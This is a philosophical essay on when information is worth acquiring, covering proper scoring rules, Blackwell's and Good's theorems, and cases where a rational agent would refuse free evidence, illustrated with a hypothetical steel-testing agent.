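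Which score to use also becomes a factual question about the decisions the agent is likely to face. Levinstein considers his credence that his house will burn down in the next year. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a great deal because it affects how much he would pay for insurance, so his score should be sensitive to small differences near 0. But he would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million, so the logarithmic score is too sensitive extremely close to 0. For rain, most of his decisions depend on whether his credence is above or below about 0.5, so the weights should be largest there. *Weighted Brier Score* applies similar reasoning to models that predict medical risks, and recommends unequal weights when something is known about the likely decisions.

 

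*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) starts from the same average over thresholds that gives half the Brier score. By contrast, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), developers often train a classifier with a proper score, such as the logarithmic score, and then choose the final model by its performance at a single threshold. That choice makes sense if users will always act at that threshold, as the bolt agent does.

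Accuracy alone doesn't settle how much each proposition matters or how much utility to give up for accuracy, and Pettigrew leaves both to the inquirer. If a score is an average of practical losses, as Levinstein reads it, the decisions the agent expects to face determine both. Levinstein notes that people are much more likely to have to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so rain counts for more. Since the losses are already in units of utility, the expected fall in the score is the most utility an agent should give up for an experiment.

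The reading has limits, some of which Levinstein states. He assumes that an agent's credences do not affect the events they are about, and that the agent places no direct value on its beliefs. Strict propriety also requires the agent to leave open the possibility of a bet at almost any price. A bolt agent that is certain it will only ever decide whether to use this steel does not meet that requirement. Its score puts all the weight on a price of 0.6, so credences of 0.61 and 0.99 serve it equally well. The agent paid per tonne will use the steel regardless, so its score puts no weight on any price.

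### When every goal gives the same ranking

Some pairs of experiments rank the same way whatever the agent's goals. In Levinstein's example, one polling company asks 5,000 people how they will vote and another asks 50, with equally sound methods. Nobody who wants to know who will win should prefer the smaller poll, because anyone with the larger one could randomly discard all but 50 answers.

The statistician David Blackwell made this idea precise. Experiment B is a *garbled* version of experiment A if someone could produce B's results by randomly altering A's, without any further information about the state of the world. For example, someone with a perfect test of the steel could imitate the 90% test by randomly reversing one reading in ten. By Blackwell's theorem, A is worth at least as much as B to every agent, whatever its options and utilities, if and only if B is a garbled version of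 A.

Half of the theorem is easy to prove, because an agent with the better experiment can garble the results itself and so achieve anything the garbled results would allow. The harder half is that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, then garbling the first can reproduce the second. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two possible states, such as sound and flawed. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

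Neither test A nor test B is a garbled version of the other. To imitate test B, someone with the results of test A would have to sound an alarm for 36% of flawed batches. Since flawed batches never show the grain pattern, the alarm would have to sound for 36% of all batches without the pattern. Half of sound batches also lack the pattern, so the alarm would sound for at least 18% of sound batches, twice the rate in test B. Test B's results can't be used to imitate test A either, because flawed batches can produce either reading, so any rule that picked out half the sound batches would sometimes pick a flawed one.

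The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) connects this ordering to accuracy in *And one more post on comparing experiments*. He asks when one experiment is at least as good as another by every proper score, and finds that the mathematics is the same as Blackwell's. So one test of the steel is at least as useful as another to every agent exactly when every proper score rates it at least as highly. A particular score and a particular goal can rank two experiments in opposite orders only if neither experiment is a garbled version of the other. Many real choices are like this, because tests often differ in the kinds of mistake they make as well as the number.

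### What another decision adds

Blackwell's theorem compares experiments across all agents. In *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, De Lara (2025) instead compares agents, asking when one values every experiment at least as much as another does. In De Lara's example, a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant will choose a starter. A diner who will choose both a starter and a dessert values any information about the food at least as much as the first diner does. A diner who will choose either a starter or a dessert, but not both, may value it more or less than the first diner does.

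De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proves that this pattern is general. Every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in a second exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision, with their payoffs added. Adding options to a single decision does not guarantee this. If a buyer offered the bolt agent 100 for the batch, sound or flawed, the agent would sell it, and even a perfect test would become worthless.

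Adding a second decision can change which test is more useful. Suppose the bolt agent can also guarantee the batch to a bridge builder, gaining a further 20 if it is sound and losing a further 180 if it is flawed. The agent should give the guarantee only if its credence that the batch is sound is above 0.9. 40% of the time, test A makes the agent certain that the steel is sound, so the test's value rises from 0 to 8. Test B never raises the agent's credence above 0.85, so its value stays at 3.6. With only two decisions, the agent already prefers test A, which the Brier score also favours.

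This example depends on the threshold of the new decision. A guarantee that required a credence above 0.6 would have increased test B's advantage. An agent with many uses for the same fact will rank evidence as the Brier score does only if the thresholds for those uses are spread fairly evenly. Otherwise its ranking will match that of some other score.

### Whether usefulness explains accuracy

If every accuracy score is an average over decisions, one might conclude that accuracy is just a form of usefulness. Levinstein's version of this view has the advantages of explaining why scores should be strictly proper, giving an agent grounds for choosing one, and needing only the kind of value that decision theory already uses. Anyone who rejects it needs another answer to the question in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) of which strictly proper score to use. According to Levinstein,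 most accuracy-first epistemologists think that a single score is correct for everyone, and they usually choose the Brier score.

But the theorem establishes only a correspondence between practical decision problems and proper scores, which does not determine which explains the other. Pruss observes that the correspondence holds in both directions, yet nobody infers from it that people want sound bolts for the sake of accuracy. Inferring that people want accuracy for the sake of things like sound bolts requires a further premise, and Levinstein supplies one by assuming from the start that all value is practical. He does not claim to have refuted those who think accuracy is valuable in itself, and he allows that they may yet find a satisfactory account of why scores should be proper.

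*Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* reports that James Joyce, the philosopher who pioneered accuracy arguments for the laws of probability, thinks purely epistemic arguments justify the constraints on measures of accuracy, whatever any particular agent prefers. On his approach, the match between the Brier score and a uniform spread of bets would be a useful fact about the score, but not the reason for using it. This is somewhat plausible, because hardly anyone expects to face bets at every price with equal probability and equal stakes. If the Brier score is still the right measure for everyone, it must be right for some reason other than the decisions they expect to face.

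The two readings imply different choices when the decisions an agent expects to face change. Suppose two agents both choose test A, one because it wants a good Brier score and the other because it expects to be offered a bet on the steel at a price that could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. Then both learn that their only decision will be whether to use the steel, at the usual threshold of 0.6. The agent that wanted to bet well should switch to test B, while the agent that wants accuracy for its own sake still has a reason to prefer test A.

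## When a rational agent would refuse free information

Under the conditions of Good's theorem, an agent does not expect to lose by reading a free report, whether it wants sound bolts or accurate beliefs. If a condition fails, the agent may do better not to read the report. But reading it need not lower both expected accuracy and expected utility. If reading the report would make the agent more accurate but less successful, a norm of pursuing accuracy favours reading it, while the agent's goals favour not reading it.

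A weaker norm, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have, would not create this conflict. Good thought his theorem justified this norm, but Bradley and Steele (2016) argue in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that he confused it with the maxim that people should always seek new evidence if it is free. An agent that leaves the report unopened can still follow the weaker norm, because the report's contents are not yet part of its evidence. On the divided view, where epistemic norms govern only belief, refusing to look is never an epistemic fault.

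### Spoilers

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, but could find out who the villain is before choosing. Knowing this would spoil the novel, and the reader would then choose the biography, so it is rational to choose without finding out.

Defenders of the theorem usually argue that this information is not really free. Bradley and Steele argue this about spoilers and surprise parties, where the knowledge itself changes how good the outcomes are. Once the reader counts the lost suspense as a drawback, the choice is an ordinary trade-off.

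Schwarz's analysis suggests that such drawbacks are hard to rule out in advance. Someone who finds out that the butler did it also learns that they know it, and this second piece of knowledge is what ruins the suspense. The theorem requires exactly one possible result to be true in every state. But if each result includes "and I now know this", none is true in the states where the agent doesn't look. Schwarz concludes that realistic learning never meets the requirement exactly. This is harmless for the bolt agent, because its steel is equally strong whether or not the agent knows how strong it is.

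### When others know that the agent knows

Information can also do harm through other people's reactions. Wheeler discusses a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne, in which neither player knows which of two equally likely states they are in. Player 1 can play safe and get 1, or trust player 2 and get 2 if player 2 cooperates and 0 otherwise. If player 1 trusts, player 2 gets 2 by cooperating, whatever the state. Player 2 also has two selfish moves, and the state determines which one yields 3 and which yields nothing.

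If player 2 doesn't know the state, player 2 expects 1.5 from either selfish move and so cooperates. Player 1 therefore trusts player 2, and both get 2. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this, player 1 expects a selfish move and plays safe, which leaves player 2 with at most 1.5. Player 2 is worse off because player 1 knows that player 2 is informed. If player 2 could learn the state in secret, player 1 would still trust player 2, who would get 3.

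Learning the state would make player 2 certain of the truth about it, which would raise player 2's expected accuracy, but learning it would also lower player 2's expected payoff. Player 2 has no false beliefs and makes no mistake in reasoning. A norm of pursuing accuracy therefore gives player 2 a reason to learn the state, even though player 2's goals do not.

### Predictors

The theorem requires that an agent's options not influence the state of the world, but they can still be *evidence* about it, and decision theorists disagree about how to handle this. Causal decision theory evaluates an option by what it would bring about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good the news would be that the agent had chosen it. Schwarz gives counterexamples to the theorem under both theories.

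In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. In a variant, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. An agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, because it would get $1,000 more. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so evidential decision theory recommends against looking.

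In Schwarz's example for causal decision theory, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes the agent is disposed to take when it has no reason to prefer either. The agent can read a note that says which box holds the dollar and is 90% likely to be right. If it leaves the note unread, it will choose as the psychologist expected and get $1. If it reads the note, it will take the box named there and expect only $0.90. Yet if it starts with credence 0.5 in each box, reading the note would cut its expected squared error about where the dollar is from 0.25 to 0.09.

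In another of his cases, the information is only about the weather. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she predicted that it would not. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box and expect $1. Looking would convince it that she had predicted it would look, so it would take the black box, which is worth $0.50 by its present credences.

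Whether looking would make this agent more accurate also depends on whether causal or evidential reasoning is right. On evidential reasoning, looking is evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the agent's new confidence would be well placed. On causal reasoning, looking can't change what the predictor did, and the agent now thinks its new confidence would be misplaced half the time.

### Doubt about one's own updating

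The theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will conditionalize on what it learns. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that reasonable agents should not be certain of this, even if they always do conditionalize. Whether an agent will update correctly is an empirical matter, and brain damage or the gambler's fallacy could interfere. Neth adds that AI agents can malfunction.

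The bolt agent's 70% test is worth nothing to it, because even a "flawed" reading should leave its credence just above the 0.6 it needs to use the steel. Suppose the agent thinks it might overreact to such a reading and lower its credence to 0.55. It would then scrap steel that it now thinks it should use. Its expected loss from taking the test is 3 times the probability of overreacting, so any chance of overreacting is a reason to refuse the test.

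Taking the test would improve the agent's expected accuracy even if the agent were certain to overreact to every "flawed" reading. Its expected squared error would fall from 0.16 to about 0.145, compared with 0.143 if it updated correctly. After a "flawed" reading, its credence would be closer to the correct value than 0.8 is, but on the wrong side of the only threshold that matters to its goal.

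A rational agent would also refuse useful information if she thought she was too likely to overreact to it. In one of Neth's examples, Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. Seeing the first toss should raise her credence that the second will match it to 2/3, and she could then take a small bet with an expected value of 1/3 of a dollar. But she might overreact, become 90% sure, and take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which has an expected value of −$2 by her current credences. She should refuse to watch the first toss if she thinks her chance of overreacting is above 1/7.

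Neth proves that this holds generally. If an agent's errors in updating are unrelated to which option is best, any doubt that it will update correctly makes free information worth refusing in some possible decision, and such doubt never makes information more valuable. He thinks this explains why teachers grade papers without seeing names and why investors avoid checking their shares every day. He also notes that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model of how to make AI agents defer to humans relies on information never having negative value.

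The result weakens the theorem less in practice than it may seem to. The 90% test is worth 19 to the bolt agent, and the agent should still take the test unless it thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that it will do the opposite of what the reading supports.

### Credences without exact numbers

Many philosophers think that evidence is sometimes too thin to support an exact credence, and represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one. Bradley and Steele's example has two urns with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin will select an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

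Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, its credence in black is exactly 0.5, and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows, its credence in black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst case, a rule called gamma-maximin, would then refuse the bet, whichever urn the coin selected. It would therefore give up anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

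Wheeler uses a similar case to argue against the defence that the information in every apparent exception is not really free. Osborne held that exceptions arise only in games, since someone deciding alone can ignore unwelcome information. Wheeler's agent is deciding alone and learns only how a fair coin landed. After learning this, it would choose a certain loss of 50 cents over a gamble that it valued at 0 beforehand. No one else reacts to what the agent knows, and learning the result does not change how good the outcomes are.

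Wheeler's case defeats the hidden-cost defence for agents that follow gamma-maximin, but that rule may be at fault. Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and they prefer a rule that excludes an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. This rule permits an agent to refuse to learn which urn it is, but never requires it to. They compare an agent with imprecise credences to a committee. Each member would want to know which urn it was if she alone controlled the bet, but she can't be sure the committee will bet as she would.

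It is unclear what a norm of accuracy would require, because the Brier score applies to exact credences and so does not determine whether knowing the urn makes up for having no definite view about the colour. A norm of using all one's evidence is clearer, since it requires the agent to take account of the urn once the agent knows it. But Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that agents with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information relevant to what they are trying to predict.

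### An infinity of serial numbers

Probability theory usually requires *countable additivity*, the rule that if the possibilities on an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists require this only for finite lists. Under this weaker rule, an agent may regard every whole number as equally likely, with a credence of 0 in each.

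Suppose a flawed batch has serial number 1 with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, while a sound batch is equally likely to have any whole number. Seeing any particular number would make the bolt agent certain that the batch was flawed, since its credence that a sound batch would have that number is 0. The agent now expects 50 from using the steel, but it knows that it would scrap the batch after reading the number, so it would give up as much as 50 to avoid reading it.

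Good's proof fails here because an option's expected utility no longer equals the sum of its parts for each result. The possibility that the steel is sound adds 80 to the value of using the batch but nothing to the part for any particular serial number. Neth cites Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who have shown that such credences can lead agents to avoid information. In 2008 they wrote that the only theory they knew of that never permits paying to avoid free data requires a single, countably additive prior.

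The agent has no reason to read the number for the sake of accuracy either, because by its current probabilities, doing so would raise its expected squared error about the steel from 0.16 to 0.8. An agent whose instruments have finitely many possible readings would never face this problem.

### Extra weight on the worst case

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an agent may give less than full weight to its chances of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring them. Using the batch of steel has a worst outcome of −150 and a 0.8 chance of 250 more. An agent that squares its chances values this at −150 + 0.64 × 250 = 10, so it uses the batch.

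Now suppose that a quarter of sound batches, and no flawed ones, have a blue sheen. If the agent looks, it has a 0.2 probability of seeing the sheen, in which case it will use the steel and get 100. If it sees no sheen, its credence that the batch is sound will fall to 0.75. It will then value using the steel at about −9, so it will scrap the batch and get nothing. Looking therefore gives it a 0.2 chance of 100, which it values at 0.04 × 100 = 4. Since it values not looking at 10, it should refuse to look, although looking would reduce its expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.15.

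Critics object that people could exploit such an agent, for example by charging it 5 to keep the batch covered. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, report the reply that the agent would do better to look and then use the steel regardless, but it knows it wouldn't do so, so that outcome was never available. They leave open whether rational agents may weigh risk this way. They also report Buchak's suggestion that refusing free evidence seems odd because it is *epistemically* irrational. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that nobody who accepts risk-avoidance as rational can give this explanation.

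### A clock with no numerals

Ahmed and Salow's main example concerns inexact observation. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbours, so if the hand points at 53, the viewer learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, though it is odd. At every other position, the viewer likewise becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. Suppose the viewer can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or on even that pays $1 if it wins. They should buy neither bet without looking, but after a glance they will always buy the losing one.

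The example works because the viewer does not know exactly what they have learned. If they knew that their evidence was "52, 53 or 54", they could work out that the hand pointed at 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is, and would reject this description of the case. Ahmed and Salow reply that this assumption is far from obvious, so if the theorem depends on it, the theorem is not a platitude. An agent that could inspect an exact record of its own sensor readings would avoid the problem. The theorem can still hold for some other kinds of imperfect evidence, and *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends it to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, provided the agent updates in a particular way.

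A glance raises the expected squared error about whether the hand's position is odd or even from 0.25 to 0.44, but lowers the expected squared error about the hand's direction, summed over the 60 positions, from 0.98 to 0.67. A norm of accuracy could therefore favour looking or not looking, depending on how it weights the two errors.

### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with the principle that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. An agent that can pick a separate option for each answer can also pick the same option for every answer, so it has all its old choices and some new ones. This argument requires only that the agent can rank its options consistently, not that it maximizes expected utility.

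On this account, looking is rational only as a way to achieve such dependence. Glancing at the clock makes the viewer's bet depend on the hand's position in the worst possible way. The risk-weighted agent would like to use the steel whether or not it has a sheen, and looking would prevent it from following that policy.

An action can depend on the facts without depending on the agent's beliefs about them. Ahmed and Salow describe a computer that places a bet according to some feature of a coin that the bettor can't observe and may never learn. In the factory, a gate that diverted flawed steel to the scrapheap would bring the bolt agent 80 in expectation, as much as a perfect test would, but would leave its credence that the batch was sound at 0.8. Even a free, perfect test would then do nothing more for the agent's goal. A norm of accuracy would still favour the test, because it would remove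 an expected squared error of 0.16.

### Which refusals divide goals from norms

The serial number example shows only that the theorem's conditions are narrow, because looking would be bad for both the agent's accuracy and its goal involving bolts. The clock example shows the same if the only question is whether the number is odd or even. The urn example is inconclusive because it depends on a disputed rule of choice and on how to measure the accuracy of imprecise credences. The risk-weighted agent's refusal shows a conflict between its goals and accuracy only if its attitude to risk is rational and does not also apply to accuracy.

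Osborne's game and the psychologist's boxes are better evidence that goals and norms can conflict. In each, looking would make the agent more accurate but leave it worse off, even though nothing is wrong with its credences or how it updates them. The same can happen when an agent doubts its own updating, as in the 70% test, because an imperfect update may make a credence more accurate while moving it across a threshold for action.

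A defender of the theorem could say that player 1's loss of trust, like the reader's loss of suspense, means the information isn't free. But if any harm from being informed means the information isn't free, the claim that free information does no harm is true by definition and wouldn't help player 2 decide whether to look.

Both views are consistent with all of these refusals. If accuracy gives player 2 a reason to look, the lost payoff can outweigh it, and if only goals matter, accuracy gave player 2 no reason to look. But Good's theorem cannot be used to derive a general duty to look from an agent's goals, because in some of these cases looking would work against those goals.

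## Which of many untested beliefs are worth testing

An agent has more beliefs than it has time to check, even when checking would do no harm. Suppose the bolt agent holds 1,000 untested beliefs about its factory, such as how much weight the crane can lift and which shelf holds the spare fuses. It has a credence of 0.95 in each, and about 50 are false. The beliefs are independent, so learning whether one is true gives no evidence about the others. A perfect test of any belief lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

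An agent loses nothing by relying on a belief if it is true and loses L if it is false. The agent also has a safe option, such as hiring a bigger crane, that costs s whether or not the belief is true. Suppose the belief has a 1 in 20 chance of being false and the agent would rely on it without a test. If a test finds the belief false, the agent can take the safe option and save L − s, so the test is worth 0.05 × (L − s).

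| Beliefs | L | s | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Nothing turns on the answer | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Testing all 1,000 beliefs would gain 212 (80 × 0.4 + 20 × 9) and lose 1,000, for a net loss of 788. Testing only the 20 high-stakes beliefs would gain 180 and lose 20, for a net gain of 160. This is the best the agent can do, but the agent will find only about one error and leave about 49.

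### What to make of the remaining errors

On the goals view, the agent has done nothing wrong by leaving these errors. About 45 of them are among the 900 idle beliefs and lose it nothing. The other four will lose it 10 each, or 40 in total. Finding them would take 80 tests at 1 each, and correcting them would save only 32, because the four safe options would use up the other 8.

On the epistemic view, all 49 errors are defects, and testing an idle belief improves accuracy as much as testing a high-stakes one. Each test removes an expected squared error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Whether the agent should run more tests depends on how much utility that gain in accuracy is worth. If reducing squared error by 0.01 is worth 1 unit of utility, each test is worth an extra 4.75 units, and the agent should test everything. If a reduction of 0.1 is worth 1 unit, each test is worth only an extra 0.475.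 Testing one of the 80 middling beliefs is then worth 0.875, still less than the utility the agent gives up to run the test, so it should test the same 20 as before.

In this example the two views imply the same order of testing, because accuracy adds the same amount to the value of every test. They differ only on where to stop. With unequal credences they could differ on the order too, as they did for the pebbles and the steel.

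On the divided view, the agent is not at fault for the errors if the evidence supports a credence of 0.95. It correctly expects about 49 of its remaining 980 untested beliefs to be false. It would be at fault if it forgot they were untested and began to treat them as certain.

### When idle beliefs might become important

An idle belief may not stay idle. Suppose each of the 900 has a 1% chance of becoming a high-stakes belief like the 20. A test of it is then worth 1% of 9, or 0.09. At a price of 1 the agent should still leave all 900 untested, but at a lower price it might not:

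| Price of a test | Beliefs worth testing | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | None | 50 |
| Between 0.4 and 9 | The 20 high-stakes beliefs | 49 |
| Between 0.09 and 0.4 | Those 20 and the 80 middling beliefs | 45 |
| Below 0.09 | All 1,000 | 0 |

At a price of 0.05, an agent that cares only about bolts should therefore check all its beliefs, just as an agent devoted to accuracy would.

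However, the 0.09 figure assumes that the agent must test now or never. If it could run the same test just as easily later, it should wait and see which beliefs become important. On average only nine of the 900 will, so the agent would run nine tests instead of 900. Testing beliefs that don't yet matter makes sense mainly when the agent may need the answer in a hurry, or when the evidence will disappear. For example, the agent might check where the fire exits are before there is a fire.

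### Tests that depend on each other

Adding up the values of separate tests works only if the beliefs, and the decisions that rest on them, are unrelated. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, borrow a distinction from the economics of goods. Pieces of information are *substitutes* if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and *complements* if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither figure alone reveals much about the gap between them.

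When tests are substitutes, the first can make the second worthless. Suppose the 900 idle beliefs all came from one manual, which is either entirely right or entirely wrong, with a 0.05 probability of being wrong. Checking any one belief would settle the rest, so the first test would be worth 900 × 0.09 = 81 and any further test would be worth nothing. Beliefs that are not worth checking individually may therefore be well worth checking as a group if they share a source.

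Two tests can be complements, worth running together even though neither is worth running alone. Suppose an agent could run its press at double speed, which would gain 3 if the bearings and the coolant pump were both sound and lose 97 if either was not. It should do this only if it is more than 97% sure that both are sound. It is 95% sure of each, and so about 90% sure of both. A good result from either test would raise this only to 95%. Neither test alone would change what the agent does, but the two together are worth 0.9025 × 3, or about 2.7, and cost at most 2. An agent that valued the tests one at a time would run neither.

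There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 beliefs out of 1,000, so the agent cannot compare them all. Chen and Waggoner show that if the tests are substitutes, an efficient procedure can find a selection worth at least 63% of the best one within a fixed budget. Without that condition, a procedure must evaluate exponentially many selections to guarantee any fixed share of the best value. They also give a largely negative answer to whether any non-trivial pieces of information are substitutes for every decision. An agent therefore usually can't tell from the tests alone whether it is safe to consider them one by one, because this also depends on how it will use the results.

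### Why a little information may be worth nothing

The agent could spread its effort over all 1,000 beliefs instead of testing 20 thoroughly. Suppose a test that is right with probability r takes 2r − 1 units of effort, so that a coin toss takes none and a perfect test takes 1. With 20 units, the agent could give every belief a test that is right 51% of the time. This would gain it nothing, because a bad result would only lower its credence in a belief from 0.95 to about 0.948, and it would go on relying on that belief as before.

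For one of the high-stakes beliefs, the agent should choose the safe option only if its credence falls below 0.9. A test has to be right about 68% of the time before a bad result will do that. Beyond that point the test's value rises steadily:

| How often the test is right | 51% | 65% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for a high-stakes belief | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6.2 | 9 |

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value, so if more information is worth anything, its value must at first grow faster than its quantity. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that buyers will therefore not buy small quantities of information, their demand will jump as the price changes, and they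 will tend to specialize. If the bolt agent could buy any accuracy at a proportional price, it would buy a perfect test of each high-stakes belief if that test cost less than 9, and otherwise buy nothing.

This result also holds for accuracy. Any informative test reduces expected squared error, but the first small improvement over a coin toss reduces it very little. At credence 0.95, a test that is right 51% of the time reduces the error by about 0.0000036, and one that is right 52% of the time reduces it by four times as much. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a condition for the result that depends only on how the information improves, not on what the agent wants. On both views, then, an agent that can run only weak tests of this kind has a reason to concentrate them on a few questions.

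Chade and Schlee point out that the result can fail when two options are equally good to begin with, because even slight evidence can then decide between them. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result also depends on how one measures information. If the measure is, for example, the expected fall in entropy, and the agent can choose the most useful test of each size, then even the first small amount of information has positive marginal value. A perfect test that has a 1% chance of working, and otherwise gives no result, removes about as much entropy as a test that is right 57% of the time. For a high-stakes belief, the 57% test is worth nothing, but the 1% chance of a perfect test is worth 0.09. An agent can therefore gain from a few thorough checks even when the same amount of information, spread thinly, would be useless.

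### The cost of deciding what to test

So far the agent has known which 20 beliefs are important. Suppose it has to work this out by thinking about each of the 1,000 beliefs in turn. If each belief it thinks about subtracts 0.1 from its gain, sorting them all subtracts 100 and reduces its net gain from 160 to 60. At 0.2 per belief, sorting subtracts 200, which is more than the 160, so the agent would do better not to start.

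The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this problem in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and later work. They treat a piece of thinking as an action with its own value. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives their definition of a computation's value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the loss from performing the computation. The agent should stop thinking and act once no available computation has positive value.

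This extends the value of information from tests of the world to results the agent could produce by thinking. But finding the best sequence of computations is generally intractable. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), one reason is that the effort needed to find one optimal step could often go into many decent steps, which together achieve more. A common shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last. *Learning to select computations* (2017) notes that this works when each computation helps less than the one before, but otherwise leads to too little thinking. This is the same mistake as valuing the bearing and pump tests one at a time.

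The bolt agent would probably do better with a crude rule. Suppose it already files its beliefs by subject, and the 50 beliefs about heavy machinery include 15 of the 20 high-stakes ones. If it sorts only those 50, at 0.2 each, and tests the 15 high-stakes ones, it gains 15 × 8 − 10 = 110. It misses five beliefs it should have tested, but it does much better than if it sorted everything or nothing.

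The agent would follow a rule such as "always check claims about heavy machinery" without asking what each check would achieve. The rule would still be justified by the bolts it saves on average, as would a policy of investigating every unexplained noise.

### Beliefs not worth keeping

The agent could also deal with an idle belief by forgetting it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivia. *Epistemic Sanity or Why You Shouldn't be Opinionated or Skeptical* (2022) develops the idea for reasoners with limited memory and time. Someone who believes every A is a B need not also store the belief that a particular A is a B, since they can work it out when they need it. Likewise, a bolt agent that believes every bolt in a crate is 40 millimetres long need not keep a separate belief about each bolt.

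This is a problem for anyone who wants to minimize error, because deleting the 900 idle beliefs would remove about 45 errors without any tests, and deleting all 1,000 would remove every error. *Epistemic Sanity* points out that a measure of total inaccuracy favours having no beliefs, while a measure of total accuracy favours having a belief about everything. It proposes a measure that rewards true beliefs and penalizes false ones. By that measure, the 49 errors matter less than they seem to, because they come with about 931 truths.

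The two views give different reasons for forgetting. On the goals view, the agent should keep an idle belief if its expected benefit exceeds the loss from storing it. If the belief becomes important after the agent has forgotten it, the agent must take the safe option and lose 20, instead of relying on the belief at an expected loss of 10. If the chance of the belief becoming important is 1%, remembering it is worth 0.1. The agent should store it if the loss from storage is less than that, even though testing it at a loss of 1 would be a waste.

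*Epistemic Sanity* instead recommends keeping beliefs that are likely to help the agent acquire further truths. This lets a defender of the epistemic view ignore trivia without mentioning practical goals, as does weighting questions by how many other questions they bear on. But it would not reliably pick out the 20 beliefs that the agent most needs to test for its goal.

### Possibilities missing from the list

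An agent may also rely on an assumption it has never considered, which is therefore not on its list of beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) discusses a story from colonial India in which a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras. It has not occurred to him that people might breed cobras to collect the bounty. They do, many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor could not have valued a test of a possibility he had not thought of, but the result at least shows him that something is wrong.

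In their other example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as they expect. They would discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, which their belief gives them good reason not to do. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the agent's beliefs lead it to act in ways that produce only evidence those beliefs can explain.

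The governor's mistake suggests that an agent should put some effort into watching for surprises of any kind, for example by counting the cobras. But the tribe could watch the sunrise forever without being surprised, so an agent would have to change what it does to find an error like theirs.

### Certainty

As with the steel, if the bolt agent were certain of one of its high-stakes beliefs, it would see no value in testing that belief, either for its goal or for accuracy. An observer with a credence of 0.95 in it would value the same test at 9.

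An ordinary result wouldn't correct the agent's certainty either, because under conditionalization a credence of 1 stays at 1 after the agent learns anything to which it had given a nonzero probability. If the agent had given the result a probability of 0, conditionalization doesn't define its new credences. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agents another set of credences to adopt after an event the agents had thought impossible. These let an agent recover from a mistaken certainty if the evidence happens to arrive. But the agent doesn't expect to need them, so they give it no reason to look for that evidence.

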